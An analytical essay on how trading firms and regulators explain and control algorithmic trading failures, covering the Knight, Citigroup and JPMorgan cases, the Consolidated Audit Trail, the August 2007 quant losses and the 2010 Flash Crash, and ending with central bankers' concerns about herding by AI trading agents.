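In 2013 Germany passed a High-Frequency Trading Act that required firms to tag orders with the algorithm that generated them. A regulator who saw a suspicious pattern could then find out from the firm which algorithm was responsible. The sociologist Nathan Coombs interviewed regulators about the rule for a 2016 study. According to Min and Borch's summary of the study, the regulators knew the Act was imperfect, but Coombs found that it gave compliance officers more power and brought them closer to their firms' daily operations.

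That makes sense, since somebody has to decide what counts as a separate algorithm and keep the list up to date. A compliance officer with that job has a reason to question the developers, who have a reason to answer. Coombs acknowledged that his account might look "rose-tinted" and that the regulators might think too well of their own work. The summary doesn't mention any trade that a tag helped someone explain, so the study is better evidence of a change in who asks the questions than of an improvement in the answers.

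How much a tag helps depends on what it identifies. If Knight had tagged its orders by router, every order would have been labeled SMARS, and the staff would have known which system to disconnect but not which function inside it was at fault. A tag identifying the function would have been more useful if the code that was actually running had generated it. If Knight had instead derived the tag from the flag on customers' orders, which was supposed to start the new program, the eighth server would have labeled Power Peg's orders with the new program's name, and the staff would have had even more reason to uninstall the wrong code.

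### The Consolidated Audit Trail

A firm's records cover only its own orders. Regulators used to follow trading across the whole US market by combining records from many sources, including "blue sheets", originally paper questionnaires that brokers filled in about their trades. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls this process cumbersome, slow and prone to error. Regulators took five months to publish their account of the 2010 crash.

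In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build a single system, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Brokers and exchanges report when they receive, route, change, cancel or fill an order. The system links these reports using identifiers, so an investigator can follow an order from the customer through several brokers to the exchange. Electronic blue sheets cover only completed trades, so they are of little use against spoofing, where the cancelled orders are the evidence.

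The SEC approved the plan for the CAT in 2016, and the exchanges reported that it was complete in July 2024, twelve years after the order to build it. It is much larger and more expensive than expected.

| | 2016 estimate | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Records a year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion (2024) |
| Annual cost | $55.8 million | $248 million (first 2025 budget), $156 million (2026 budget) |

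Dividing the first 2025 budget by the previous year's volume gives about $1.60 per million records, less than half the $3.80 implied by the original estimate. The system costs more mainly because there is far more to record.

Because of privacy concerns, the SEC also stopped requiring the CAT to hold customers' names, addresses and other personal details, and in January 2026 it allowed the exchanges to delete those already collected. Investigators can still follow one customer's trades under a code, but they have to ask the brokers who the customer is.

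An appeals court threw out the SEC's plan for funding the Consolidated Audit Trail in July 2025, mainly because the agency hadn't justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. In November 2026 the SEC proposed rescinding the 2012 rule, as Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports. The SEC would then own and run the system with money from Congress, and brokers and exchanges would keep reporting much the same data. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

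The proposal would also require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time. If one broker's clock is 50 milliseconds fast and another's is 50 milliseconds slow, their timestamps would differ by a tenth of a second. Knight's router made almost 150 trades in that time. An investigator comparing two brokers may therefore be unable to tell which acted first and which was reacting to the other.

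Even with perfect clocks, the CAT would mostly help regulators describe what happened. It tracks each order from start to finish, but to explain a decision, investigators also need the code, parameters and inputs, which they have to get from the firm. In its April 2026 release, the SEC was still asking the public how effective the system was.

### Fifteen years of missing trades

Records can also be wrong without anyone noticing. The SEC found in a July 2016 order that Citigroup's main US broker had left trades out of its blue-sheet reports from May 1999 to April 2014. The program that compiled the reports was supposed to ignore branch codes from 089 to 100, which the firm had set aside for tests. In the late 1990s Citigroup introduced codes for real branches that included letters, such as 10B and 10C, and the program treated them as part of the test range. That would happen on a computer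 that sorts letters before digits, as IBM mainframes do, because 10B would then fall between 089 and 100.

Like Knight's reused flag, the filter was harmless until somebody gave an old code a new meaning. Citigroup left 26,810 trades out of its answers to more than 2,300 requests, an average of about 11 per request. Investigators who received a long list of trades could not see that any were missing, and some may have drawn the wrong conclusion about who had been trading before a merger or a profit warning.

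Citigroup eventually found the error but took nine months to tell the SEC and start supplying the missing data. It paid $7 million and, unusually, admitted the findings. Finding the error let the firm explain what had gone wrong, but too late to help any investigation that had already closed.

JPMorgan had a similar gap in the records it used to watch for market abuse. In March 2024 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined it about $348 million. The OCC found that the bank had failed to monitor billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 venues worldwide. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, added a $200 million penalty that May. JPMorgan said it had found the problem itself. It also said that most of the missing data came from one venue and largely concerned clients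 who traded through the bank.

A surveillance system with missing data produces fewer alerts, which looks the same as having fewer problems. Staff could have investigated every alert promptly for years without learning that whole streams of orders never reached the system.

A simple count can expose this kind of gap. Suppose Alder's router sends 20,000 child orders in a day and its surveillance system receives 19,400. Anyone can subtract and find that 600 are missing without understanding either system. The two counts have to come from separate sources, because two counts from the same faulty program can match even when both are wrong. Counting also can't find records that are present but wrong, so it would have missed all of Citadel's mismarked orders.

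JPMorgan said it later reviewed the missing data and found no misconduct by its employees and no harm to clients or the market. It could review the data only because they still existed elsewhere, which is a good reason to keep raw records that nobody has a use for yet.

### Start from the absurd order

Tests let a firm find out what its software will do before a customer's money depends on it. After Citigroup was fined over the $444 billion basket, the law firm Linklaters advised other firms to test the whole flow of an order, from entry to booking. Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design* explains that this can expose faults in the data passed between systems and gaps between their controls.

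Testing is difficult because so many problems can occur together. Citigroup's accident combined five, from a missing price feed to a short-staffed monitoring desk. If a tester lists 20 such problems, testing each one alone takes 20 tests, testing every pair takes 190, and testing every combination of five takes 15,504. Those 15,504 tests would include Citigroup's combination only if the tester had listed all five of its problems.

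It is much easier to start with an absurd order, disable each safeguard that depends on a price feed or a person's attention, and see what still stops it. This won't find every fault, but it needs only a few tests and no theory of how such an order might arise.

RTS 6 also requires conformance testing, which checks that an algorithm works properly with the systems of the exchange or broker it connects to. An exchange's test can show that Alder's orders arrive in the right format and that its cancellations work, but it won't show that Alder is sending ten times too many orders if each one is valid.

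Firms use simulated markets to test how an algorithm behaves. The FCA found in its 2025 review that some firms invented stressful scenarios, others replayed past crises, and some did both. The better ones added new crises to their tests soon after they happened. Some firms gave more thought to whether an algorithm would work than to whether it might manipulate the market, and left checking for manipulation to the staff who review trades afterwards. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendors' simulations.

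The recorded prices in a replay don't react to the algorithm under test, and more historical data can't fix this. If Alder tests an algorithm that sells a million shares in a minute, the price will move just as it did on the day of the recording, when Alder sold nothing. The test will therefore make the algorithm look safer and more profitable than it is.

### Small first orders

Most firms in the FCA's review released their algorithms slowly after testing. Some sent small pilot trades to the live market and examined each one closely. Many also repeated the full approval process when they moved an algorithm to a new market, even if it had worked elsewhere for years.

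A pilot finds common faults quickly and rare ones hardly at all. If a fault affects one order in 1,000, a pilot of 100 orders has a chance of

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

of meeting it. A 95% chance would take about 3,000 orders. Small orders may also miss faults that only large ones trigger.

Knight installed its new code in stages, a few servers at a time, but sent no flagged orders through them during the rollout. One flagged order to each of the eight servers would have started Power Peg on the faulty one. At seven trades a second and about $1,700 a trade, a runaway order would have built up a position of roughly $714,000 in a minute. That would have cost Knight about $50,000 at its actual rate of loss, or nothing on a test connection.

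Knight could also have rehearsed uninstalling the code. A test with one server and one flagged order would have shown within a few minutes that the old version was no longer safe to return to. Firms put more effort into testing changes than into testing how to undo them because they expect the changes to work. But staff usually undo a change after something has gone wrong, when they have little time to think about what the old version will do.

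### Lists of algorithms

An inventory lists each of a firm's algorithms, along with its purpose, its owner, who may run it and where it trades. Mondaq's *Effective governance of algorithmic trading in wholesale markets* reports that in 2018 the FCA and the PRA described a comprehensive inventory as the foundation for effective controls. That year the FCA found that some firms had no suitable way even to identify their own algorithmic trading, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA flags algorithmic trading concerns*.

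By 2025 most of the ten firms the FCA reviewed had a complete inventory of their algorithms. The most useful inventories listed the limits on each algorithm as well as its intended behavior. Such a record would have helped Citigroup's covering desk, which was watching orders it didn't normally see.

An inventory's accuracy depends on the people who maintain it, and Knight's description of its own controls was wrong for months before anyone corrected it. Inventories also tend to leave out the most dangerous algorithms. In 2012, an inventory compiled by asking each desk what it used would have missed Power Peg, because Knight hadn't used it since 2003. One compiled from the code on the servers would have included it.

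### How long a fault survives its reviews

According to Charles Russell Speechlys, RTS 6 requires an annual self-assessment and validation, which senior managers must review. In validation, people who didn't build a system check whether it works as intended. Its value depends on how likely they are to find a fault and how often they look.

Suppose a fault appears at a random moment between two annual reviews, and each review has the same chance, *p*, of finding it. The average wait in years is

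1/p − 1/2

| Chance that one review finds the fault | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 7 months |
| 50% | 18 months |
| 20% | 4.5 years |

Citadel had to review the logic of its order marks every year, but the fault lasted five years. If each review had a 50% chance of finding it, the chance of missing it four times in a row would have been about 6%. More likely, the reviews had little chance of finding it. Reviewers who use the same checklist every year will probably keep missing the same fault, so a firm gains more from changing the method or the reviewer than from repeating the review.

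The Citadel and AXA Rosenberg cases both meet the first half of the test. An internal review at Citadel eventually found the fault, and an AXA Rosenberg employee found the error by comparing two models. But by then Citadel had made millions of wrong marks, and AXA Rosenberg's clients had lost large sums.

These cases give too gloomy a picture, because reviews, pilot trades and code checks must catch many faults that outsiders never hear about. But nobody has published a count of those faults, so most of the evidence that reviews find faults early comes from the firms that do the reviews.

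US bank supervisors have long asked for independent validation of models. In 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and the OCC said that banks should subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who are competent, independent of the developers and influential enough to get things changed. Validators should examine the reasoning behind a model, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. AXA Rosenberg was an investment manager, so the guidance didn't cover it, but its research staff in 2009 lacked the influence that effective challenge requires. The employee who found the error was competent and challenged the model, but he couldn't make Barr Rosenberg correct it.

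In April 2026, the supervisors replaced this guidance with a version that gives banks more freedom to fit their checks to their size and risks. The new version leaves out generative AI and AI agents because the supervisors consider them new and quickly changing. Banks therefore have detailed advice on validating conventional trading models, but less on the systems their staff would find hardest to explain.

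### What the FCA found in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's review is the best available evidence on whether trading firms carry out these practices. It found that self-assessments had improved since 2018 and that most firms understood the rules better. Most also had formal procedures for releasing algorithms and a clear definition of a material change, meaning one important enough to need fresh approval. Some had a way to catch changes that staff had wrongly classified as minor. This is a sensible precaution, given that Knight's programmers moved Power Peg's counter in 2005 without testing the effect.

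Other firms had out-of-date policies, unsophisticated simulations, or self-assessments that left out whole topics, such as outsourced IT and the training of compliance staff. Some gave their boards no information about new releases. At some, a few employees had to handle a large volume of alerts about possible market abuse. Some firms that used outside algorithms lacked a good technical understanding of how the vendor had developed them.

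The comparison with 2018 is loose. According to Professional Adviser, the earlier findings came from investment banks, investment managers and firms that trade for themselves, while all ten firms in 2025 were firms that trade for themselves, so part of the apparent improvement could reflect the different mix of firms. The FCA also relied heavily on documents, and firms can get better at writing self-assessments without getting better at explaining their software. Min and Borch point out that the EU rules behind RTS 6 use words like "suitable" and "appropriate" without defining them, so a firm might comply on paper while doing little to make markets safer.

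The FCA required attestations from two of the firms, a fifth of the sample, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a response to a freedom of information request. An attestation is a formal statement by a senior person that the firm has made the necessary improvements or will make them. By the time of that response, the FCA had sent no further data requests as part of its continuing work on these controls. An attestation gives one person a strong reason to find out whether the firm's claims are true, but Knight's chief executive had also signed a certificate, and he sincerely believed what it said.

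The findings on banks were less encouraging. The FCA's *Wholesale banks supervision* (2026) lists algorithmic trading controls and data management among the key areas in its update of 2 November 2026. Of the failures behind this warning, the undetected monitoring gaps that Jakubowski reported are especially worrying because they resemble JPMorgan's, and JPMorgan's fines had given every large bank a reason to count its own records more than two years before the update.

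### Tyler Capital's imaginary disaster

Tyler Capital went further than the rules require. In the autumn of 2018, it hired a leading US law firm to run a simulated disaster and a mock lawsuit for the company. Min and Borch describe the exercise using interviews and internal documents.

The staff started with the result they feared and worked out how it could happen. In their scenario, several simultaneous failures made the firm's strategies interact badly. The trading system built up large, aggressive positions and set off a market panic while its monitoring tools weren't working properly. To get this result, the staff had to relax some of the firm's controls. This was useful because it showed which controls normally prevented such a disaster.

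The lawyers then asked the searching questions a regulator would ask after a real event. The staff had to account for their procedures and methods to people who hadn't helped design them. The lawyers concluded that the protections around the system were "extremely strong", but the firm still formalized and strengthened some of its monitoring procedures afterwards.

The praise deserves some caution because Tyler was paying the lawyers and the verdict comes from its own documents. The changes to its monitoring are better evidence, because a firm that only wanted praise had no need to make them. The staff practiced describing and defending how they ran the system, but this didn't necessarily make its learned strategies easier to explain. Min and Borch don't report that anyone discovered why the system made a particular trade.

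But of the practices here with a detailed public account, only this one clearly came in time. The firm found things to improve before it had lost any money, without a real accident or an unhappy client to prompt the questions. A firm that can't afford a leading law firm could do this more cheaply by picking an odd trade from last week and giving the person on duty an hour to explain it from the records.

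## Can one firm stay in control when the outcome depends on other firms' algorithms?

A trader at Tyler Capital might be able to explain everything the firm's system did last week and still be unable to predict what other firms' systems will do tomorrow. In August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds lost between 5% and 30% of their value in about two weeks, although their software was apparently working as designed. The most likely reason is that other funds with similar holdings had started to sell.

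### Three days in August 2007

Most of these funds were market-neutral. They bought some shares and sold short an equal amount of others, so a general rise or fall in the market was supposed to make little difference to them. Computer models picked the shares, often several hundred at a time. David Viniar, then Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a bell curve, even one such move would be unlikely in the lifetime of the universe.

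The funds kept their trading records secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, built a simple strategy to stand in for them. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short the ones that did better:

position in a share = −(its return yesterday − the average return yesterday) / number of shares

If the average share rose 1% and one company's shares rose 3%, the strategy bets against that company. It makes money when sudden price moves partly reverse, as they often do. Khandani and Lo tested it on several thousand US shares from January 1995 to August 2007, ignoring trading costs.

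The strategy's average return fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.15% in 2006, which the researchers attribute partly to growing competition. Funds could make up for this by borrowing. In 1998 the simulated fund held $2 of positions, counting both purchases and short sales, for every $1 of its own capital. By 2006 it needed almost $8 to earn the same return. The table shows the results at each level of leverage, the ratio of positions to capital. The last two columns follow a fund that starts Tuesday with $100 million and 8:1 leverage.

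| August 2007 | Return at 2:1 | Return at 8:1 | Fund that stays in | Fund that sells out on Thursday evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | $95.4m | $95.4m |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | $84.6m | $84.6m |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | $74.9m | $74.9m |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | $92.6m | $74.9m |

The fund that sold out on Thursday lost a quarter of its money and missed Friday's recovery. Khandani and Lo call the decision to cut risk "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". Nobody knew on Thursday that a recovery was coming, and a fund that had lost that much might not have survived another bad day.

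Suppose Alder runs a fund with $100 million of capital, $400 million of shares it has bought and $400 million of others it has sold short. A rival with much the same holdings needs cash and closes its positions. Its selling pushes down the shares Alder owns by 1%, and its buying pushes up the shares Alder has sold short by 1%. Alder loses $4 million on each side, a total of 8% of its capital, although the market as a whole hasn't moved that day. It still has $800 million of positions but only $92 million of capital, so its leverage has risen from 8 to 8.7. To get back to 8, it has to close $64 million of positions, which moves prices further against every fund that holds them.

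Khandani and Lo think something like this happened that week. Perhaps a large firm with losses on mortgage investments sold its shares because they were the easiest to sell. The S&P 500 rose on both Tuesday and Wednesday, so a general fall in the market can't explain the early losses. Friday's rebound also suggests forced or hurried selling, because prices probably wouldn't have recovered so fast if the strategies had permanently stopped working.

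Alder's managers could have described every position that week and explained why the model had chosen it. Predicting the loss would have been much harder, because it depended on who else owned the same shares, which hedge funds keep secret. A risk model estimates future losses from past ones, and nothing similar had happened before. Khandani and Lo tested their strategy on data from August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, and the strategy showed no sign of stress. Past data also made the strategy look safer than it was, because funds using it bought what others were selling, which smoothed out price movements. The resulting calm seemed to justify more borrowing.

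The funds had also become alike without having to copy each other. Their models searched the same historical data and found the same patterns, and many funds used risk software from the same few vendors. Khandani and Lo illustrate the danger with a deliberately arbitrary strategy of buying shares with odd identification numbers and shorting those with even ones. If enough funds followed it and a large one had to sell out, all of them would lose money, and they couldn't find out why by studying the strategy.

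A fund could have protected itself by borrowing less. At 2:1 leverage, it would have lost less than 7% in the three days. But it would also have earned only a quarter as much in ordinary times, and its clients might have left for a rival that borrowed more. Khandani and Lo doubt that funds could agree to limit their borrowing, since each would gain by breaking the agreement while the others kept it.

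Khandani and Lo acknowledge that their evidence is indirect. They had no fund's records and couldn't tell whether the first seller was forced to sell or chose to. In a follow-up with the same main title, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011), they dated the selling more precisely. Their simulations suggest a short burst on the morning of 1 August and a longer one from the open until 1 p.m. on Monday 6 August, the day before the big losses reported in the first paper. They also conclude that from 8 August, firms that normally stood ready to trade temporarily withdrew their capital, so there were fewer buyers just when the funds most needed them. Using portfolios built on five common valuation measures, they found that the selling had begun in July and continued until the end of the year.

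### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Less than three years later, a similar chain of reactions took minutes and affected the whole US share market. Prices had been falling since the morning because of Europe's debt crisis. Then a mutual fund in Kansas City began selling 75,000 E-mini S&P 500 futures worth $4.1 billion.

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund starts to sell |
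| 2:41 | The steepest part of the fall begins |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| About 2:48 | E-minis have risen 3.8% since the pause |
| About 3:00 | Most shares have largely recovered |

In September 2010, the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) jointly reported that the fund's algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price (*Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). If other traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next.

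High-frequency traders bought many of these contracts at first, but after about ten minutes they tried to get rid of them, often by selling to each other. *Moore's Law vs. Murphy's Law in the Financial System* (Lo, 2017) compares this to a "hot potato". If this trading raised the volume to 50,000 contracts a minute, the fund's algorithm would sell 4,500 a minute, even though the extra volume came from traders who didn't want to keep the contracts. Total volume that day was 5.1 million contracts, compared with an average of 2.4 million over the previous three days, according to slides on *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's records.

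Other algorithms, which trade on price differences between futures and shares, spread the fall to the share market. The Dow Jones index fell by as much as 998.5 points, or more than 9%, and most of that drop happened in about four and a half minutes.

Meanwhile, the NYSE's price data was delayed. According to Min and Borch, the feed it sold directly to trading firms was only about 0.008 seconds behind on average. But for several stocks, NYSE prices took more than 20 seconds on average to reach the public feed, which combines data from all the exchanges. High-frequency firms trade on the direct feeds and use the public one to check them. When prices on the two feeds differed, many firms' systems automatically stopped trading, in what the joint report calls "feed-driven integrity pauses".

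This was sensible for each firm, because an algorithm with wrong prices can lose a lot of money quickly. But suppose ten firms each offer to buy 1,000 shares of a company, the first at $20.00, the next at $19.99, and so on down to $19.91. Someone then sells 5,000 shares.

| Firms that have paused | Lowest price the seller gets |
|---|---|
| None | $19.96 |
| The one offering $20.00 | $19.95 |
| Any six of the ten | 1 cent, if only a stub quote is left |

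If one firm is cautious, the seller gets a cent less on the last shares. If six are, real offers to buy cover only 4,000 shares, and the last 1,000 sell at whatever absurdly low offer remains. Some shares traded at a penny that afternoon, and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

The CME's pause came from a safeguard against chains of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. IFM (2011), a paper from a financial education institute, explains that when the exchange's system detects such a chain, it briefly stops trades from going through, though traders can still enter, change or cancel orders. According to CME Group, the E-mini reopened at 1,056.75 and reached 1,097 within three minutes.

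### The dispute over the cause

The joint report treats the large sale as the trigger, in a market that already had too few buyers. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, replied that the 75,000 contracts were only about 1.3% of the day's trading. This objection is weak because traders passing the same contracts back and forth inflated the day's total, while the fund only sold. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that regulators had earlier identified one firm, evidently the one behind the fund, that executed only sell orders between 2:32 and 2:51 p.m.

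*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010) sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts into six groups by how they behaved. Only 16 belonged to high-frequency traders. The paper concluded that these traders didn't start the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the selling, which broadly agrees with the joint report.

There is more disagreement about the late data. The joint report says that integrity pauses did not play "a dominant role". Min and Borch cite Aldrich and colleagues as challenging this view. But Aldrich and colleagues also find the joint report's account of the large sale consistent with the data, which narrows the disagreement. They find that irregularities in the data feeds closely matched both the start of the crash and the recovery, but leave open whether these caused the crash or were a symptom of the frantic trading. Late data could have made firms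 stop trading, but a flood of orders could also have delayed the data.

US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader, in April 2015, and he pleaded guilty to spoofing in November 2016. Lo reports that, according to the Department of Justice, Sarao's orders made up 20% to 29% of all the E-mini sell orders on the exchange's book between 11:17 a.m. and 1:40 p.m. Chicago time. That period ended at 2:40 p.m. in New York, a minute before the steepest part of the fall. His orders may have weakened the market beforehand, but they are a poor explanation for what happened afterwards. Borch (2016), in *High-frequency Trading, Algorithmic Finance, and the Flash Crash*, says that his role remains contested.

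The CME's own review soon after the crash found no evidence of improper trading, although Sarao's orders had been on its book for more than two hours. If the exchange could miss that when it could see every order, a trading firm that saw only its own orders had little chance of working out what was happening.

### Would better-run firms have prevented it?

Sociologists and organization researchers have argued for decades about whether good management can prevent this kind of accident. Perrow developed his normal accident theory, which fitted the origin of Knight's failure rather well, from the near-meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in a system whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled. Complex interactions occur in "unfamiliar sequences, or unplanned and unexpected sequences" that people can't see or can't immediately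 understand. Tight coupling means that each part's output feeds straight into the next with little slack. Perrow thought that safety devices often make matters worse by adding complexity and encouraging overconfidence. He wanted society to give up technologies whose risks outweighed their benefits, including nuclear power.

High-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centers, do dangerous work for years with few accidents. Researchers who study them argue that good organization and habits can prevent failures. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe identified five features of these organizations, and earlier cases show what each might look like at a trading firm.

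| Feature | Meaning | A trading example |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Looking for small errors and reporting them | Knight lacked it when it repaired only the system that had quoted prices from test data |
| Reluctance to simplify | Distrusting the first easy explanation | Knight's staff lacked it when they blamed the newest code |
| Sensitivity to operations | Knowing what is happening now | Citigroup's covering desk lacked it during the $444 billion order |
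| Commitment to resilience | Preparing to recover, and learning from incidents | Tyler Capital showed it when it wrote a post-mortem about its cut cables |
| Deference to expertise | Letting those who know most decide, whatever their rank | AXA Rosenberg lacked it when its chairman overruled the employee who found the error |

Min and Borch test both theories on the Flash Crash and think Perrow describes the market well. Thousands of traders were reacting to each other, and devices meant to protect firms helped spread the trouble. But one safety device, the CME's five-second trading pause, apparently ended the fall in futures. In Perrow's terms, it briefly loosened the coupling. Five seconds is barely long enough for a person to react, so most of the orders that arrived in time presumably came from software.

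Perrow's theory also doesn't predict how often accidents will happen or how bad they will be. Min and Borch cite studies that found about fourteen small flash crashes on an average trading day, which would be roughly 3,500 a year. This supports the idea that such events are normal, but hardly anyone notices most of them. Borch argues that even the crash of May 2010 had limited economic effects, far milder than those of the 1987 crash, and that it became famous partly because it fitted older fears about technology and crowds. Perrow applied his theory sparingly. He refused to call the 2008 financial crisis a normal accident because he blamed it on wrongdoing. By that standard, whether the 2010 crash was a normal accident depends partly on how much Sarao contributed to it.

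High-reliability research has a different weakness because it studies organizations with unusually good records, most of them public bodies with no competitors. An air traffic control center doesn't lose customers to a less careful one, as a cautious hedge fund might have in 2006. The research also focuses mainly on what happens inside each organization, but a fund with all five features would still have lost money in August 2007 if it had owned the same shares as other funds.

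Min and Borch add that high-reliability practices in individual firms can make the whole market less stable. A careful firm should check its data, limit its losses and stop trading when in doubt. But when many firms do this at once, prices fall further, which gives other careful firms a reason to stop too. Min and Borch still recommend these practices because they prevent collapses like Knight's, but they also want rules for the whole market.

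When a firm stops trading, it hurts the market if it was supplying what others needed, as the market makers were on 6 May. But if the Kansas City fund's algorithm had stopped selling once the price had dropped by, say, 2%, it would have helped everyone else. The fund would have kept some futures it wanted to sell, but it would also have avoided selling them near the lowest prices of the day. So a price limit on a large order can protect both the firm and the market, while a loss limit that makes a firm sell in a hurry may protect the firm but harm the market.

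### Pausing the whole market

Circuit breakers stop everyone at once, so no firm has to worry about leaving or staying alone. In its reply to the joint report, CME Group also asked for brief pauses like its own, and uniform price limits, in all markets for shares and related futures. The CME was praising its own system, but it had a good argument for uniform rules, because orders go elsewhere when one market slows down. According to Min and Borch, many orders meant for the NYSE went to Nasdaq on 6 May, Nasdaq's systems struggled with the volume, and the NYSE's halts did nothing to calm the market.

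The SEC and the exchanges began with a six-month trial. If a share in the S&P 500 rose or fell by 10% within five minutes, trading in it paused for five minutes, PLANSPONSOR reports. The rule would have paused trading in a falling $40 share at $36, long before it reached a penny. It would have done less to limit the start of the crash, when the index fell by about 3% in four minutes.

The US also has circuit breakers that stop the whole share market. They did not trip in May 2010, and regulators later lowered the first threshold to a 7% fall in the S&P 500 in a day. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, they stopped trading for 15 minutes on four days. Prices kept falling for some days afterwards, as one would expect when bad news is real, but the penny trades did not recur.

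China introduced market-wide circuit breakers in January 2016 but suspended them that same week, after falling prices tripped them on two of the first four trading days. Investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts, and many people thought this had made the falls steeper. A pause therefore seems to work best when it is short and hard for traders to predict, as the CME's was.

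Circuit breakers also work only in the markets that have them. In October 2014, the price of US Treasury notes rose sharply for six minutes and fell back over the next six, with no apparent cause.

### Making market makers stay

Another remedy is to require some firms to keep trading. The NYSE used to rely on specialists, people on the trading floor who had to buy when prices were falling and sell when they were rising, even at a loss. Some took advantage of their position. But Min and Borch cite MacKenzie's observation that the few specialists still working in May 2010 limited some of the turmoil.

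Modern market makers have much weaker obligations. Min and Borch found that the London Stock Exchange's standard agreement required market makers in derivatives, such as futures and options, to be present for only half of a normal trading day. CME Amsterdam had the same rule and also excused them during "extreme volatility". Under either rule, a market maker could be absent for all of a half-hour crash and still meet its obligations, and CME Amsterdam's exception applied when others needed market makers most.

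A stricter rule would cost market makers money. If a market maker has to keep buying and holds $10 million of shares when the price falls by 9%, it loses $900,000 on paper. On 6 May it would have recovered most of this within half an hour, but in a lasting crash it would not, and it can't tell which kind of crash it is in. It would probably charge for the risk by quoting worse prices on ordinary days, or stop being a market maker. The rule would also need an exception for firms that can't see what their own systems are doing, as Tyler Capital couldn't when it used its kill switch. That exception would cover the integrity pauses of 2010 if firms honestly believed that their data were wrong.

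Min and Borch also suggest limiting how much trading firms borrow, because borrowing ties firms to each other's losses. This would have helped in August 2007, but it would have helped less in the Flash Crash, where missing buyers and late data probably mattered more than debt.

### Seeing what other firms hold

The funds of August 2007 were in danger because they owned the same shares and didn't know it. No firm could have found this out alone, but a regulator that collected everyone's holdings could have. When Khandani and Lo wrote their first paper, no US agency was responsible for monitoring the risk that hedge funds posed to the financial system as a whole. They discussed a proposal for a body that would investigate financial crashes the way the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes. The Consolidated Audit Trail would only partly fill this gap, because it records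 orders for shares and options but not for the futures in which the Flash Crash began.

A regulator with such data would still have to decide what to tell the funds. A public warning that too many of them owned the same shares could start the rush to sell it was meant to prevent. A private warning to each fund might work better, although the first to receive it would have an advantage over the rest.

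A more recent paper, Haynes's *From latent risk to market collapse* (2026), treats flash crashes as failures of several safeguards at once. It uses the Swiss Cheese Model from aviation safety, in which each safeguard is like a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The safeguards Haynes considers include circuit breakers, firms' controls on their algorithms and human intervention. The paper is conceptual and offers no new data on which safeguards work.

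The model does help explain why adding safeguards can reduce risk less than expected. Suppose there are five safeguards, and each misses one dangerous event in ten. If they fail independently, all five will miss only one event in 100,000. But if the same late data feed or sudden fall in prices can disable all of them, they could all miss close to one in ten. Haynes therefore recommends safeguards that are diverse as well as numerous. A trading firm could, for example, have at least one control that doesn't depend on market data, such as a fixed limit on how many shares it will hold. This limit would still work when prices were wrong, and it wouldn't force the firm to sell just because everyone else was selling.

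## How far do these lessons apply to organizations that run on AI agents?

Central bankers are asking whether AI agents could get caught in the same kind of selling as the hedge funds of August 2007. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned at a conference in June 2026 that agents that respond in the same way to the same prompts or triggers could make prices swing more widely when markets are already under stress (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*).

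Suppose ten firms each have a trading agent with a one in ten chance of selling its shares after a certain kind of bad news. On average, one firm sells. If the agents decide independently, three or more will sell together only about 7% of the time. If all ten run on the same model and react to the news in the same way, all ten will sell together 10% of the time, and otherwise none will. Each firm could test its own agent thoroughly and find the same one in ten chance in both cases.

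Real firms would give their agents different instructions and data, so the truth probably lies somewhere in between. The Bank, Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulations to learn which features of an agent's design cause herding. Breeden said this work "can also explore" safeguards that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty models caused a meltdown. That is more tentative than Computer Weekly's headline, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

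In January, MPs on the Treasury Committee had already accused the Bank and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to "potential serious harm", Computer Weekly reports. The committee also wanted stress tests designed for AI. In April, Breeden (2026) rejected the accusation in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She wrote that financial firms did not yet seem to use generative AI or agents in a way that threatened the whole system, though the risks could grow quickly. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on agents in payments and markets.

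Simulations can show how herding might start, but not how many British firms run agents that would herd. Stress tests of actual firms would give a better idea, but there are few agents to test for now because British firms rarely let agents execute trades.

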